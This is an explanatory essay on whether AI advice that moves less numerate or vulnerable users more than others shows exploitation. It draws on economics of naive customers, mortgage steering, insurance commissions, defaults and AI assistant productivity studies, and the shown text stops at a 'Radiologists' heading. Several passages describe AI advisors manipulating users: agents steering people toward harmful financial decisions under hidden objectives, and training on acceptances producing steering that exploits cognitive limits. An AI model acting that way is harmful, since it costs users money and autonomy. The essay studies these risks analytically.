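# Do Larger Effects on Vulnerable Users Show That AI Advisors Exploit Them?

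## What is being inferred when AI advice moves some people more than others?

An AI advisor is an AI system that recommends an option, or argues for one, while the user keeps the decision. Suppose a bank adds a savings assistant to its app and switches it on for a randomly chosen half of its customers. Among customers who score badly on a short test of numeracy (skill with percentages, interest and similar concepts), the assistant raises the share choosing Fund X by 20 percentage points. Among the rest, it raises that share by 6 points. The assistant could be exploiting people who are bad with numbers, but an honest and fairly good assistant might produce the same two figures, and it is hard to say how strongly they support the conclusion that it exploits them.

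The *choice shift* is the change the advisor causes in the share of people choosing an option, which in the example is 20 points in one group and 6 in the other. (The bank can say "causes" because the split was random.) A *vulnerability marker* is a measured trait or circumstance that researchers take as a sign of limited ability to judge advice, such as the low numeracy score in the example. The *effect gap* is the choice shift among users with the marker minus the shift among users without it, or 14 points. The *promoted option* is the one the advisor recommends or has instructions to favour, in this case Fund X.

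People in weak financial positions already use AI advisors. The data company JD Power asked 4,000 people about their finances and found that 40% had turned to AI for help in the previous three months (WXXI News, *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?*, 2026). The largest group of these users was people JD Power calls "overextended", meaning they are a bit over budget and carry some debt.

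Using an AI advisor or thinking highly of it doesn't prove that its advice changed a person's choice, so that change has to be measured directly. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) reports a pension experiment in which the content of the AI's recommendation had a substantial causal effect on the portfolios people chose. Of the participants who revised their portfolio, 95% moved in the recommended direction, and they went about half the suggested distance. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants make a donation decision after talking to a chatbot, another person or nobody. Participants rated the chatbot as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors, but those who had talked to it donated much as everyone else did.

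### What a vulnerability marker picks out

Low numeracy and old age are lasting traits that a customer brings to every decision. Haste is temporary, so a man who picks a fund on his lunch break might read every page on a Sunday. Inexperience is specific to a task. A surgeon who has no trouble with percentages can still be a novice at pensions, and she may stop being one after a few pension decisions. A researcher who groups all these people as "vulnerable users" may be combining people who follow advice for quite different reasons.

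Any marker of vulnerability shows only what could happen to someone. *Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy* (Helberger, Sax and colleagues, 2022) adopts a distinction from earlier philosophical work between dispositional vulnerability, which is potential, and occurrent vulnerability, which has materialised. A numeracy test measures dispositional vulnerability at best, so its results alone can't show that an assistant exploited anyone, because that is a claim about something that did happen.

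Helberger and colleagues also argue that practically everyone in digital markets is vulnerable in the dispositional sense. Online services collect data on how each person behaves, test different designs against one another and adjust what each user sees. Done continuously, this amounts to an automated search for any of users' biases that bring in money. Critics of universal theories of vulnerability object that such a broad concept hides the needs of particular groups. Helberger and colleagues accept that a tech-savvy user faces less risk than a naive one, but they think everyone faces some.

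If they are right, the numerate customers in the example are not a clean comparison group, because some of their 6 points could also come from exploitation. An assistant that exploited everyone's weaknesses equally well would produce no effect gap, so a small gap wouldn't rule out exploitation.

### Why nobody can simply check whether the fund was good

Finding out whether Fund X was right for the people who moved into it would settle the matter quickly. That requires a *benchmark*, an independent standard for which choice is better for the user, and one is occasionally available. If Fund Y holds the same assets as Fund X, charges a lower fee, and is otherwise identical, then Fund X is a *dominated option*, meaning it leaves the chooser worse off than an available alternative whatever happens. An assistant that moves people from Y to X is harming them, regardless of their tastes.

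Most choices are harder to judge. The same fund may suit a saver who has a second pension and can wait out a bad decade, but not one who would lie awake worrying about losses. With donations, it is hard to say what would count as a mistake. Other choices do have better and worse answers, but it can take years to learn whether a pension was well invested, an insurance policy was worth its premiums or a treatment beat the alternative, and by then the outcome reflects luck as well as the quality of the decision.

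Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, show how much work it takes to get around this problem. To assess what GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's latest model, recommends to ordinary savers, they had 1,000 American adults write prompts asking for advice on spending and investing. They also built a model of a financial life, with random income, job loss, asset returns and death, calibrated to US data. They then put the circumstances of simulated people into the real prompts and had those simulated people follow the advice year after year. Their benchmark came from life cycle theory, the branch of economics concerned with how a household should spread its saving and spending over a lifetime. Even this leaves room for argument. For instance, the advice implied unusually high patience, and whether that is a fault depends partly on a person's tastes, including how patient they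 are or would like to be.

Measuring how far advice shifts people's choices does not replace comparing those choices with a benchmark. In the pension experiment, the recommendations differed in their Sharpe ratios (expected return above a safe rate, per unit of risk), but those differences had no detectable effect on what people chose. People changed their choices, but apparently not in response to this aspect of quality.

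### What the accusation amounts to

An AI advisor *exploits* a user when it steers them by working through a cognitive limit, in a way that serves another party's interest, or the system's training objective, at the user's expense. (A training objective is the quantity that training pushes a system to increase, such as the number of recommendations users accept.) In the bank's case, suppose Fund X costs one percentage point a year more than the alternatives. Over thirty years, the difference takes roughly a quarter of a sum left invested, but only a customer comfortable with compounding would see this. The assistant emphasizes last year's return and mentions the fee in passing. If the customer chooses Fund X as a result, the bank earns more at the expense of the customer's retirement savings.

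The definition has three elements. The advice works through a cognitive limit, it serves someone else's interest or the training objective, and the user loses. Each element matters in the fund example. If the customer had understood the fee and chosen the fund for its manager, the advice would not have worked through a cognitive limit. If neither the bank nor the training objective had gained from the fund, the advice would look like a mistake. And if the customer had ended up better off, many people would hesitate to call it exploitation.

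The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) describes exploitation as taking unfair advantage of someone, and it allows that a deal can be exploitative even when both sides benefit. Vrousalis sorts philosophical accounts of exploitation by whether they locate the wrong in harm, disrespect, or a loss of freedom.

The dispute has reached consumer law, where Brenncke (2023), in *A Theory of Exploitation for Consumer Law*, complains that scholars constantly use the term "exploitation" but rarely define it. For Brenncke, exploitation requires that a person has some exploitable characteristic, such as a bias, that a business takes advantage of it and gains as a result, and that doing so is wrongful. Brenncke still requires harm, but the harm is to the consumer's autonomy, the ability to make reflective decisions, so there need be no financial loss. Suppose a traveller buys flight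 insurance because an airline's website had already ticked the box. On this view, the airline can have exploited her even if the price was fair, because the pre-ticked box led her to agree without thinking about it.

Brenncke also leaves vulnerability out of the criteria. If "vulnerable" means old or infirm, it excludes most of the people influenced by a pre-ticked box, and if it means everyone, it excludes nobody. Merely dealing with a biased customer can't count as exploitation either, because everyone has biases and exploitation would then be everywhere. Both points count against treating the 20 and the 6 as proof of exploitation. The figures show that people with a certain limitation responded more, but not that the assistant used that limitation.

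The choice of definition changes what an investigator has to find out. On the autonomy theory she can leave aside whether Fund X was a good fund, but she must learn how the assistant persuaded people. Brenncke sets aside any influence that factual information and rational argument can fully explain, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) draws a similar line between manipulation and rational persuasion. The three-part definition asks for evidence about persuasion and about loss as well. It is harder to satisfy, and closer to what people usually mean when they say that a machine is fleecing the elderly. (Statutes draw their own lines.)

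### No schemer required

This can happen without anyone at the bank intending it. Suppose the developer trains the assistant on how often customers accept its recommendations. Some phrasings lead to more acceptances than others, in a few cases because they reassure people who cannot work out the fee. Training makes those phrasings more common. No employee chose them, and perhaps none has noticed them, but the assistant is still steering customers by means of a cognitive limit, and doing so serves the training objective.

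There is some evidence that systems can find such routes without directions. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes experiments in which Sabour and colleagues gave conversational agents hidden objectives but no explicit instructions about tactics. The agents could still steer people towards harmful financial and emotional decisions. Because the experimenters supplied the objective, the result bears on the tactics and not on where a bad objective would come from. Products optimised for engagement are a better guide to that question. Several studies cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that such AI products, including some AI companions, can foster psychological dependence or reinforce harmful beliefs. A developer can pursue engagement without intending either effect.

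Intention is hard to locate in any case. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists several places to look, including the designer's aims, the product's purpose and its foreseeable effects, and adds that this gets more complicated as a system acts independently of its designer. Neither Brenncke's account nor the three-part definition requires intent. One can ask what the steering serves by examining a training objective or a fee schedule.

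### Four ways to get 20 and 6

The most charitable explanation is *assistance*: advice that moves users towards what they would choose if they understood the options and had time to think. If Fund X is a cheap, diversified share fund and the less numerate customers had mostly left their money in cash, they had more to change. People unsure of their own judgement also have reason to give advice more weight. This explanation is plausible for current systems. Choukhmane and colleagues found that following GPT-5.2's advice would move most of their respondents closer to standard guidance. Investment in the stock market would be nearly universal, mostly through diversified funds, and virtually everyone they simulated would have more than 10,000 dollars in savings by the age of 30.

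Exploitation is the story of the hidden fee.

*Honest error* is bad advice that harms users although no incentive or training objective favours the harm. The same simulations include plausible examples. After a job loss, the model recommended sharp spending cuts even to people with enough savings to avoid them, and it let portfolios drift with the market when it should have rebalanced them. No one obviously profits from these errors. Similarly, if the bank's assistant favours Fund X because of an outdated rule of thumb, numerate customers may notice the problem and ignore the advice while less numerate customers follow it. This produces an effect gap, and the less numerate customers bear most of the losses, but the assistant isn't exploiting them. A benchmark would show that Fund X was bad for them, but it wouldn't distinguish this case from the fee story.

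Advice can also move people between equally good options. Fund X and Fund Y might track the same index at the same price, and an assistant that has to name one names X. Customers with no view of their own take X, while those who already had a favourite mostly keep it. Nobody gains or loses anything. Chatbots do make arbitrary-looking picks among products. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of AI shopping recommendations, notes that repeated requests can return different products.

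These can occur together. An assistant might help customers who held only cash and overcharge those who already had a decent fund, and the 20 points would then be an average over both groups.

All four stories can produce the gap, so its mere existence refutes none of them. It can still be evidence, if it is more to be expected on one story than on the others. Write $G$ for the observed gap and $E$ for exploitation. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

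$\frac{P(E \mid G)}{P(\text{not } E \mid G)} = \frac{P(E)}{P(\text{not } E)} \times \frac{P(G \mid E)}{P(G \mid \text{not } E)}$

Only the last fraction reflects the evidence. Its denominator is the average probability of that evidence under assistance, honest error and movement between equals, weighted by how plausible each was beforehand.

How strongly the 20-against-6 gap supports exploitation depends on how much more probable the gap is under exploitation than under the other three readings. Suppose an investigator starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the assistant exploits people, and that an exploitative assistant would produce a gap like this 80% of the time. If the other kinds of assistant would produce one 70% of the time, seeing the gap should raise her estimate only to about 11%. If they would produce one only 20% of the time, her estimate should rise to about 31%. Judging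 the actual gap therefore requires knowing how often harmless or merely mistaken advisors produce gaps of that size.

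## Why might a larger shift among vulnerable users point to exploitation?

Long before banks used chatbots, economists had reason to expect self-interested advice to move some customers more than others. They call customers who overlook fees or take recommendations at face value *naive*, and those who do neither *sophisticated*. A seller can earn more from naive customers, so a seller that is free to slant its advice has the most to gain from customers who are least likely to notice. By this argument, exploitation should produce a gap like the bank's 20 against 6, and researchers have found similar patterns among human advisers.

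### Why naive customers are profitable

In *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (2006), Gabaix and Laibson start with a hotel room that costs Hilton $100 to supply. The typical guest also spends $20 on parking, phone calls and room service, which are assumed to cost Hilton nothing. Guests don't think about these extras when they book, so they compare only room rates. Competition pushes the rate down to $80, and Hilton breaks even because the extras bring in the other $20.

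A rival may gain no customers by exposing this pricing. Suppose a chain called Transparent charges $100 for a room, includes the extras for free, and runs advertisements warning people about Hilton's prices. A guest who heeds the warning does better to book Hilton's $80 room and avoid the extras by bringing a mobile phone and taking a taxi. Counting perhaps $10 for the inconvenience, her total is $90, against $100 at Transparent. The warning helps her and Hilton sells fewer extras, but Transparent gains no customer.

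Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing". Teaching a customer to avoid unnecessary costs makes her less profitable to every firm, so no firm wants to teach her, even when advertising is free. In another of their examples, a mutual fund company that explained how much fees matter would send its customers to index funds, where it earns relatively little. They also cite a survey in which only 3% of printer owners claimed to have known the printing cost when they bought the machine, though cartridges cost ten times as much as the printer over its life. Hiding prices works only if some customers are naive. If all customers were alert, they would assume the worst about any price they couldn't find, and firms would do better to publish it.

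Hilton only hides a price, but an adviser also tells the customer what to buy. In *How (not) to Pay for Advice*, Inderst and Ottaviani (2009) ask why product providers so often pay advisers by commission when commissions have such a bad reputation. One of their two answers is that commissions allow providers to exploit clients who don't realise the adviser has a conflict of interest.

Suppose an investment is worth $1,000 to half of an adviser's 100 clients and nothing to the others. An unbiased adviser recommends it only to the 50 clients it suits, so the provider takes in at most $50,000. Then the provider offers a commission large enough that the adviser recommends the investment to everyone. If the clients are naive, they still think a recommendation means the investment suits them, so all 100 will pay $1,000 and the provider takes in $100,000. If they are sophisticated (Inderst and Ottaviani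 call them "wary"), they realise that the recommendation is no longer informative. Each then faces an even chance that the investment is worthless to them and will pay at most about $500, so the provider again takes in no more than about $50,000 and also has to pay the commission.

Commissions also arise under efficient contracts with wary clients because, although they bias the advice, they can reward an adviser for finding out which product suits each client. So an investigator who discovers that the bank earns a commission on Fund X has found a motive for exploitation but hasn't yet shown that any occurred.

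In both of these examples the seller treats everybody alike. Heidhues and Kőszegi, in *Naïveté-Based Discrimination* (2017), instead consider a firm that has outside information about which customers are naive. This information makes the firm more willing to create waste to profit from customers' mistakes. Their main example is a credit market in which some borrowers underestimate the interest they will end up paying. Lenders lend more than is socially optimal because a larger loan brings in more of this unexpected interest. However, if the distortion arises only in trades with sophisticated customers, a firm that could identify naive customers perfectly would raise total welfare. Still, the credit example is a reason to worry about a savings assistant that can pick up signs of inexperience from a customer's questions.

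### From profit to a prediction

In *The supply side of household finance*, Foà, Gambacorta and colleagues (2015) make this reasoning testable with a model of a bank that sells fixed-rate and variable-rate mortgages. Sophisticated customers know which kind suits them, while naive customers don't and follow the bank's advice. The bank can't tell the two groups apart, so it gives everyone the same advice. Sophisticated customers ignore it and think less of the bank for trying to mislead them.

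The bank therefore has to balance what it gains by slanting its advice against the damage to its reputation, and the damage depends on how many of its customers are sophisticated. In an example that Foà and colleagues solve in full, the slant the bank chooses works out as

$\delta = \frac{1}{sQ} + \bar{\theta}$

where $\delta$ is the size of the slant, $s$ is the share of customers who are sophisticated, $Q$ measures how heavily reputation weighs with the bank, and $\bar{\theta}$ is a weighted average of its funding conditions, such as the cost of long-term borrowing. If $s$ falls from a half to a quarter, the first term doubles. The distortion grows as sophistication falls.

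That prediction is about whole markets, or about banks with different customers. The model also predicts the effect gap between two customers of the same bank, where the same slanted advice sways the naive customer but not the sophisticated one. This gap doesn't depend on the advice being bad, though, because naive customers in the model do whatever the bank suggests and so would respond more to excellent advice too.

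Foà and colleagues deliberately leave good advice out of their model. They use "advice" to mean only suggestions that go beyond, or fall short of, what would make up for the customer's ignorance. They reason that good advice depends on the customer's circumstances and so should not vary with the bank's balance sheet. Leaving it out is reasonable for researchers who have the balance sheets, but someone who had only the gap between vulnerable and other customers would be assuming that good advice didn't cause it, which is the point in dispute.

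### Italian mortgages

Foà and colleagues had data on 1.66 million mortgages issued by 132 Italian banks between 2004 and 2010. When a bank has to pay more for long-term money, fixed-rate lending becomes less attractive to it. The bank can respond openly by charging more for fixed-rate loans, and borrowers should consider that price. But a borrower who knows the price has no reason to care about the bank's funding costs.

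Borrowers' choices followed the banks' funding costs anyway. One measure of these costs was the extra interest a bank paid on its own fixed-rate bonds compared with its variable-rate ones. When this premium rose by one percentage point, the probability that a borrower chose a fixed rate fell by 2.6 percentage points, after allowing for the prices of the two mortgages. The banks' influence had limits, since an equally large change in the price difference between the mortgages had about thirteen times the effect. The researchers had to estimate the rate on the mortgage each borrower turned down, and errors in that estimate could be mistaken for the effect of advice. They therefore also looked at quarters when a bank left its price difference roughly unchanged, and found a fall of almost 8 percentage points.

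They then compared two groups, each about 2% of the sample. The "unsophisticated" borrowers were taking out their first loan, for less than €80,000. The "sophisticated" ones had borrowed before and were borrowing more than €320,000. In quarters with unchanged prices, the same one-point rise in the bond premium lowered the probability of a fixed rate by 8.5 points for unsophisticated borrowers and 3.6 points for sophisticated ones.

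Loan size is a rough stand-in for sophistication, and a larger loan also gives people more reason to want a fixed rate. Foà and colleagues reply that size alone should change borrowers' responses to prices and to the bank's costs in the same proportion, but their estimates don't show that pattern. The sophisticated group's 3.6-point shift fits the model a little awkwardly, since sophisticated borrowers in the model ignore the advice altogether. Perhaps experienced borrowers with large mortgages are less naive rather than fully sophisticated.

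The data also contain no record of what bank staff told anyone. Foà and colleagues infer the advice from the choices, so they have to address other ways a bank's costs might affect who gets which mortgage. A bank might turn away applicants who want the kind it would rather not sell, or it might advertise the kind it prefers. Either practice should change the bank's mix of borrowers, and they found no sign of this in the characteristics they could observe.

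The 8.5 and the 3.6 are suspicious because borrowers were responding to their bank's bond premium. That premium is the bank's problem, and honest advice has no reason to follow it from quarter to quarter. The savings assistant's 20 and 6 measure the response to having an assistant at all, and an honest assistant would produce a response too. The two gaps measure different things, so neither is a precedent for the other.

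### How a biased adviser can be better than none

Foà and colleagues conclude that further research is needed on whether the banks' advice helped or harmed their customers. In *The cost of steering in financial markets*, Guiso, Pozzi and colleagues (2022), who include three of the same economists, estimate what steering cost households, using data on all Italian mortgages. Their model assumes that sophisticated households know which mortgage is best for them, while naive ones can be steered. They estimate that the distortion from steering cost households, on average, the equivalent of 16% of the annual mortgage payment.

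A ban on steering could also hurt naive households, because steering gives them information about which mortgage to take that they would otherwise lack. Guiso and colleagues find that restricting steering might bring significant welfare losses. In a 2018 version of the same study, Pozzi, Mistrulli and colleagues had put the loss from the distortion at 19% and the loss from restricting steering at 4%. These figures depend on the model, and the first changed by three percentage points between versions. The two losses could both be real, since the bank's advice is worse than honest advice but better than no advice.

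Whether the customer loses therefore depends on what the assistant is compared with. A choice shift is the difference between the choices of people who have the assistant and those of people who don't. Even if the bank could measure how well off both groups were thirty years later, customers whose assistant quietly favoured the expensive fund might be better off, because many customers without it would have left everything in cash. Some philosophers would call the arrangement exploitative even though both sides gain. But to show that the bank took something from these customers, an investigator has to compare the assistant with an honest one.

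Guiso and colleagues also simulated a financial literacy campaign, which helped naive households and hurt sophisticated ones. Similarly, in the hotel example, if every guest learned to avoid the extras, Hilton could no longer rent out a $100 room for $80, and the guests who had always brought their own phones would pay more. So customers who seem unaffected by a slanted adviser may benefit from it.

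### Advice on the record

In *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents*, Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2017) collected advice directly from life insurance agents in India, whereas the Italian researchers had to infer it. In their field experiments, people posing as customers asked agents what to buy. Researchers can identify some policies in this market as dominated options. The agents overwhelmingly recommended these policies, which also paid them high commissions. Foà and colleagues, citing an earlier version of the study, put the share of such recommendations at 60 to 90%.

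When agents had to disclose their commission on one product, they recommended other high-commission products that had no disclosure requirement (Anagol and colleagues, 2013). This shift is evidence about motive, because ignorance doesn't explain it very well. Agents also catered to what uninformed customers already believed, even when the belief was wrong. An agent who does this can seem helpful while selling a dominated policy.

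Agents who perceived more competition recommended suitable products more often. This fits poorly with Gabaix and Laibson's pessimism about competition, but their argument concerns extras that an informed customer can easily avoid, such as hotel parking, and life insurance is not much like those.

Anagol and colleagues could make a strong case against the agents without showing a larger effect on vulnerable customers, because they had a dominated product, a change in incentives and a record of the agents' advice. But their auditors were only posing as customers and had no savings at stake, so we can't tell from the recommendations how many real customers would have followed them, or which ones.

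### Where misconduct concentrates

In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019) examine where bad advisers are found, using a database of all financial advisers in the United States from 2005 to 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, and at some of the largest firms the share was above 15%. Roughly a third of those with a record were repeat offenders. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but according to the 2016 version of the paper, 44% of those who lost their jobs found new ones in financial services.

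Misconduct was most common at firms that serve the general public, and in counties where people were older, less educated and better off. Egan and colleagues suggest that some firms "specialize" in misconduct and cater to unsophisticated customers, while others use a clean reputation to attract sophisticated ones. This is close to the mortgage model's prediction that distortion is greater in markets where fewer customers can see through it.

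County figures are a weak basis for conclusions about individuals, since the victims in an elderly county need not be its elderly residents. A commentary on the study from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society warns that aggregate results like these need careful reading. High income is not usually considered a vulnerability, and its presence here suggests that dishonest advisers may target counties with many prosperous pensioners because there is more money to take, whether or not the residents are gullible. The study also counts only misconduct that left a record, and clients who don't understand what an adviser did may not complain.

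The working paper *Loan Product Steering in Mortgage Markets* studies American borrowers whom one lender rejected and its own affiliate then approved. It compares them with rejected borrowers who found a loan elsewhere. The steered borrowers paid significantly higher interest rates, and their contracts were more likely to have prepayment penalties or payments so low that the debt could grow. Women, single borrowers without a co-signer and people in low-income areas were more likely to be steered. Greater risk is unlikely to explain the worse terms, because the steered borrowers defaulted less often than the comparison group.

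### If the gap is all there is

A researcher who studies the savings assistant has only the figures 20 and 6, with no data on funding costs, dominated policies or misconduct records.

If the gap is real, the less numerate customers follow the assistant more readily, so slanted advice would affect them more. She may have found the customers the mortgage model calls naive. But she hasn't learned whether anyone took advantage of them, and the model can't show this because it assumes that any advice is slanted.

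The bank's financial incentives should still affect the investigator's estimate, but mostly by changing the probability she starts with. In the earlier calculation, the gap raised her estimate only from 10% to about 11%, because it was nearly as probable without exploitation (70%) as with it (80%). Suppose she first reads the bank's contracts, finds that it earns an extra percentage point a year on Fund X, and raises her starting figure to 40%. If the other two probabilities stay the same, the gap then raises her estimate to about 43%, an increase of 3 points compared with 30 from the contracts.

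It is unclear how high she should start. She might start at about 7% based on the American misconduct records, though they must miss a good deal, or well above half based on the Indian insurance agents. Cheap automated advice could belong at either end. Reuter and Schoar (2024), in *Demand-Side and Supply-Side Constraints in the Market for Financial Advice*, point out that financial innovation can provide customised advice at low cost, but can also embed conflicts of interest in algorithms that neither households nor regulators can inspect.

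The theory can still apply to a savings assistant, which earns no commission, if its developer trains it on acceptances, as before. Customers who refuse a bad recommendation then have the same role as the sophisticated borrowers in the mortgage model, because each refusal reduces the system's reward. If most customers accept whatever it recommends, bad recommendations score nearly as well as good ones, and training does little to remove them.

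This gives the system no incentive to favor either good or bad advice, so any resulting harm would be error rather than exploitation. Training would produce exploitation only if the bad recommendation were easier to sell than the good one, or if the developer rewarded sales of Fund X in particular. An outsider could look for such a reward by checking whether the advice changes when the bank's margins do, much as Foà and colleagues did with bond premiums.

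Without such evidence, the researcher's conclusion depends heavily on the 70% probability that an assistant which exploits nobody would produce a gap this large. The theory of naive customers can't provide that number, because it explains why a dishonest adviser would move such customers further but explains little about how far an honest one would move them.

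## Why would honest advice also move novices most?

If people who are unsure of their own judgement rely more on advice, even an honest savings assistant should move the less numerate customers further. Simple arithmetic gives an idea of how much further. Suppose a novice and an expert each rate how well Fund X would suit them on a scale from 0 to 100, and both say 60. The novice is guessing, while the expert has compared the fund with its rivals. The assistant then tells both that the right figure is 100.

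### How much weight to give advice

A standard way to combine two estimates is to average them, weighting each by its *precision*. Precision is one divided by the expected squared error, so it is high for an estimate that seldom misses by much. If a user's own estimate is $m$ with precision $p$, and she assigns precision $q$ to the advice $a$, she moves by

$\frac{q}{p+q} \times (a - m)$

Both customers assign the advice a precision of 3. The novice gives her own estimate a precision of 1, so she moves three quarters of the way to the advised rating, or 30 points, and ends at 90. The expert gives his a precision of 9, so he moves a quarter of the way, or 10 points, and ends at 70. If both currently hold a fund they rate at 75, the novice switches to Fund X and the expert doesn't.

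How well Fund X really suits them doesn't come into the formula. It matters only for whether the movement did them any good:

| Fund X's true figure | Novice's error, before and after | Expert's error, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40, then 10 | 40, then 30 |
| 70 | 10, then 20 | 10, then 0 |
| 60 | 0, then 30 | 0, then 10 |

If the true figure is 100, the novice gains more from the advice and also makes the better choice of fund. If it is 60, both customers were right to begin with, and the novice ends up with three times the expert's error. Whether the advice is good or bad, she moves 20 points further than he does because she gives it more weight.

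If the true figure is 70, the assistant exaggerates but points in the right direction. The expert discounts the advice heavily and arrives at exactly 70, while the novice overshoots and ends up further off than she started. Advice that is honest but somewhat exaggerated can therefore help an expert and hurt a novice.

A bank that promoted Fund X for its fee would also move the novice 30 points and the expert 10, as long as customers trusted it equally. If the expert notices the slant and stops listening, as sophisticated borrowers do in the mortgage model, his $q$ falls to zero, he stays at 60, and the gap between the two effects widens from 20 points to 30. This is a reason to think a wide gap is somewhat more likely with a slanted adviser. But an expert who already rated the fund at 100 wouldn't move either, so his lack of response could mean that he saw through the advice or that he already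 agreed with it.

### Good defaults and bad ones

If the formula is roughly right, the people who respond most to a good suggestion should also respond most to a bad one. Mrkva, Posner and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Do Nudges Reduce Disparities?* with defaults, which are options that a form selects in advance. A default comes without an argument, so it isn't quite advice, but like advice it puts one option forward and leaves the decision to the user.

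In their first experiment, 825 people made five imaginary financial decisions, each with a mathematically correct answer. One question described someone who only makes the minimum payment on a credit card, for whom the best card charged 15% interest and gave no cash back. Another described someone who pays off the balance every month, for whom the best card charged 25% interest and gave 2% cash back, because the interest rate didn't matter. For each question, the researchers randomly preselected the correct answer, a wrong answer or nothing.

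Participants chose correctly 71% of the time with no default, 78% with a good one and 62% with a bad one. The defaults had over 2.2 times as much effect on people in the lower half of the sample by socioeconomic status (a mix of education, occupation and income) as on those in the upper half. People with low numeracy or little financial knowledge also responded more, and the socioeconomic difference mostly disappeared once the researchers controlled for these two traits. Differences in decision quality between participants shrank with good defaults and grew with bad ones.

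Mrkva and colleagues' explanation for this fits a low $p$. People who struggle with numbers feel more uncertain and anxious about financial decisions, and they more often work out what they want on the spot, so an option already in place influences them more.

The experiment also included three choices with no correct answer: a flight insurance policy, a laptop and a painkiller. The less numerate participants were again more likely to keep the default. These choices are the closest to the bank's case because nobody can mark the answers, and the gap appeared even though the researchers had no stake in which painkiller anyone picked. People also seem unaware of how defaults affect them. Participants predicted that they would answer correctly 65% of the time with a good default and 64% with a bad one, and the less numerate didn't expect to be any more susceptible than the others.

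This supports a fairly high probability that an assistant which exploits nobody would produce a gap like 20 against 6, but it doesn't establish 70%. The savings assistant moved one group more than three times as far as the other, a larger ratio than the 2.2 between the two socioeconomic halves, though the comparison is rough because the two studies measure effects differently. An assistant can also argue, reassure and answer questions, so its effects might vary more between people than those of a ticked box. Still, Mrkva and colleagues also found the pattern with other ways of presenting options and in people's reports of real retirement decisions.

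### Room to improve

Both customers in the example started at 60, but novices often start further from a good choice than experts do. Suppose the advice is again 100 and is correct, but the novice now starts at 20 and the expert at 90. If each puts equal weight on the advice and on their own estimate, the novice moves 40 points and the expert moves 5. The novice moves eight times as far, even though they trust the assistant equally, because her first estimate was further off.

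If novices also trust the advice more, the two effects multiply. With the earlier weights of three quarters and one quarter, the novice moves 60 points and the expert 2.5. So when experts already do what the assistant recommends, a very large gap needs no special explanation. If most of the bank's numerate customers already held cheap share funds and most of the others held cash, even a gap of 20 against 6 might look small.

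Workplaces offer some of the best evidence on this, because employers keep records of job performance. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a business software company. The company introduced an assistant that read the agents' chats with customers and suggested replies, which the agents could send, edit or ignore. Because the rollout happened in stages, the researchers could compare agents who had the assistant with agents who were still waiting for it.

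Agents using the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a 30% gain for less skilled and less experienced agents, but little change in productivity for the most skilled and experienced. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who worked without it. The gains were also largest for relatively rare problems, perhaps because agents could already handle the common ones. Room to improve therefore seems to affect how much the assistant helps across tasks as well as across people.

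Two further results strongly suggest that this gap reflects help rather than exploitation. When the software broke down, agents who had been using it remained more productive than they were before it arrived, especially if they had followed its suggestions closely. They had apparently learned something, whereas the hotel in the earlier example had an incentive to keep its guests ignorant. There was also some evidence that less skilled agents began to write more like highly skilled ones, a change that an adviser exploiting novices would have no particular reason to bring about.

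The quality of the best agents' conversations fell slightly, even though these agents followed more of the suggestions over time. The averaging formula allows for this. Suppose everyone treats the assistant's precision as 3 when it is really 1, and its mistakes are unrelated to the users' own. The novice's expected squared error still falls, from 1 to 0.625, but the expert's rises from 0.111 to 0.125. The expert has little to gain from the advice, so trusting it even slightly too much can make his estimates worse. The novice would do worse on average only if the assistant's true precision were below 0.6, making it noticeably less reliable than her own guess.

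Office writing shows a similar narrowing. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang (2023) gave college-educated professionals writing tasks from their own occupations and let half of them use ChatGPT. In the published results, for 453 participants, average time fell by 40% and quality rose by 18%. Differences between writers shrank, which Noy and Zhang attribute in the working paper to larger benefits for less able writers. This is weaker evidence about advice, since ChatGPT can write the whole memo, and a person who lets it do so hasn't weighed any advice.

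### A randomised test at Alibaba

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a four-week experiment in early 2024 at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, with 5,940 support agents in their first year on the job. Unlike the software company, Alibaba used a lottery to decide which agents got an assistant. About half received one, and it drafted a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a proposed solution.

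Agents with the assistant identified problems about 8% faster, and their average customer rating rose by 0.042 on a five-point scale. When Ni and colleagues divided the agents into fifths by their earlier ratings, the lowest-rated fifth gained 0.81 points and the highest-rated fifth lost 0.28. This looks like a more extreme version of the pattern at the software company.

Whether the weakest agents gave better help depends on the measure. Their customers were happier, but they were about as likely as before to come back within three days with the same problem. Ni and colleagues point out that company rules still determined which solutions agents could offer. Similarly, a bank that judged its savings assistant by customer satisfaction could discover thirty years later that the advice had pleased customers without improving their savings.

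The records also show how readily different agents took suggestions. The researchers checked whether the assistant's diagnosis matched the problem that the agent recorded at the end of the chat. The weakest agents used 40.4% of suggestions that matched and 37.0% of those that didn't, while the strongest agents used 19.7% and 15.5%. The weakest agents were about twice as likely to use a suggestion of either kind, and neither group was much good at telling the two kinds apart. In the formula's terms, the groups differed a lot in the weight they put on advice and very little in their ability to judge it.

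Alibaba's best agents used the assistant least, so too much trust is a poor explanation for their losses. Ni and colleagues suspect that the assistant disrupted how these agents handled several chats at once. With it, they spent longer away from each chat and replied more slowly in the later stages.

*Regression to the mean* may distort the figures for the weakest and strongest fifths. Some agents land in the bottom fifth because they had an unlucky month, and their ratings would recover without any AI. Some at the top were lucky, and their ratings will fall. Comparing agents with and without the assistant within each fifth should remove this distortion, because both groups contain equally lucky or unlucky people. But the reported effects are hard to reconcile with the overall gain of 0.042. If the statistically insignificant effect in the fourth group counts as zero, the simple average of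 the five effects is nearly four times that gain. The fifths may have contributed different amounts of data, which would explain some of the discrepancy, but luck may also have exaggerated the differences between them.

### Radiologists

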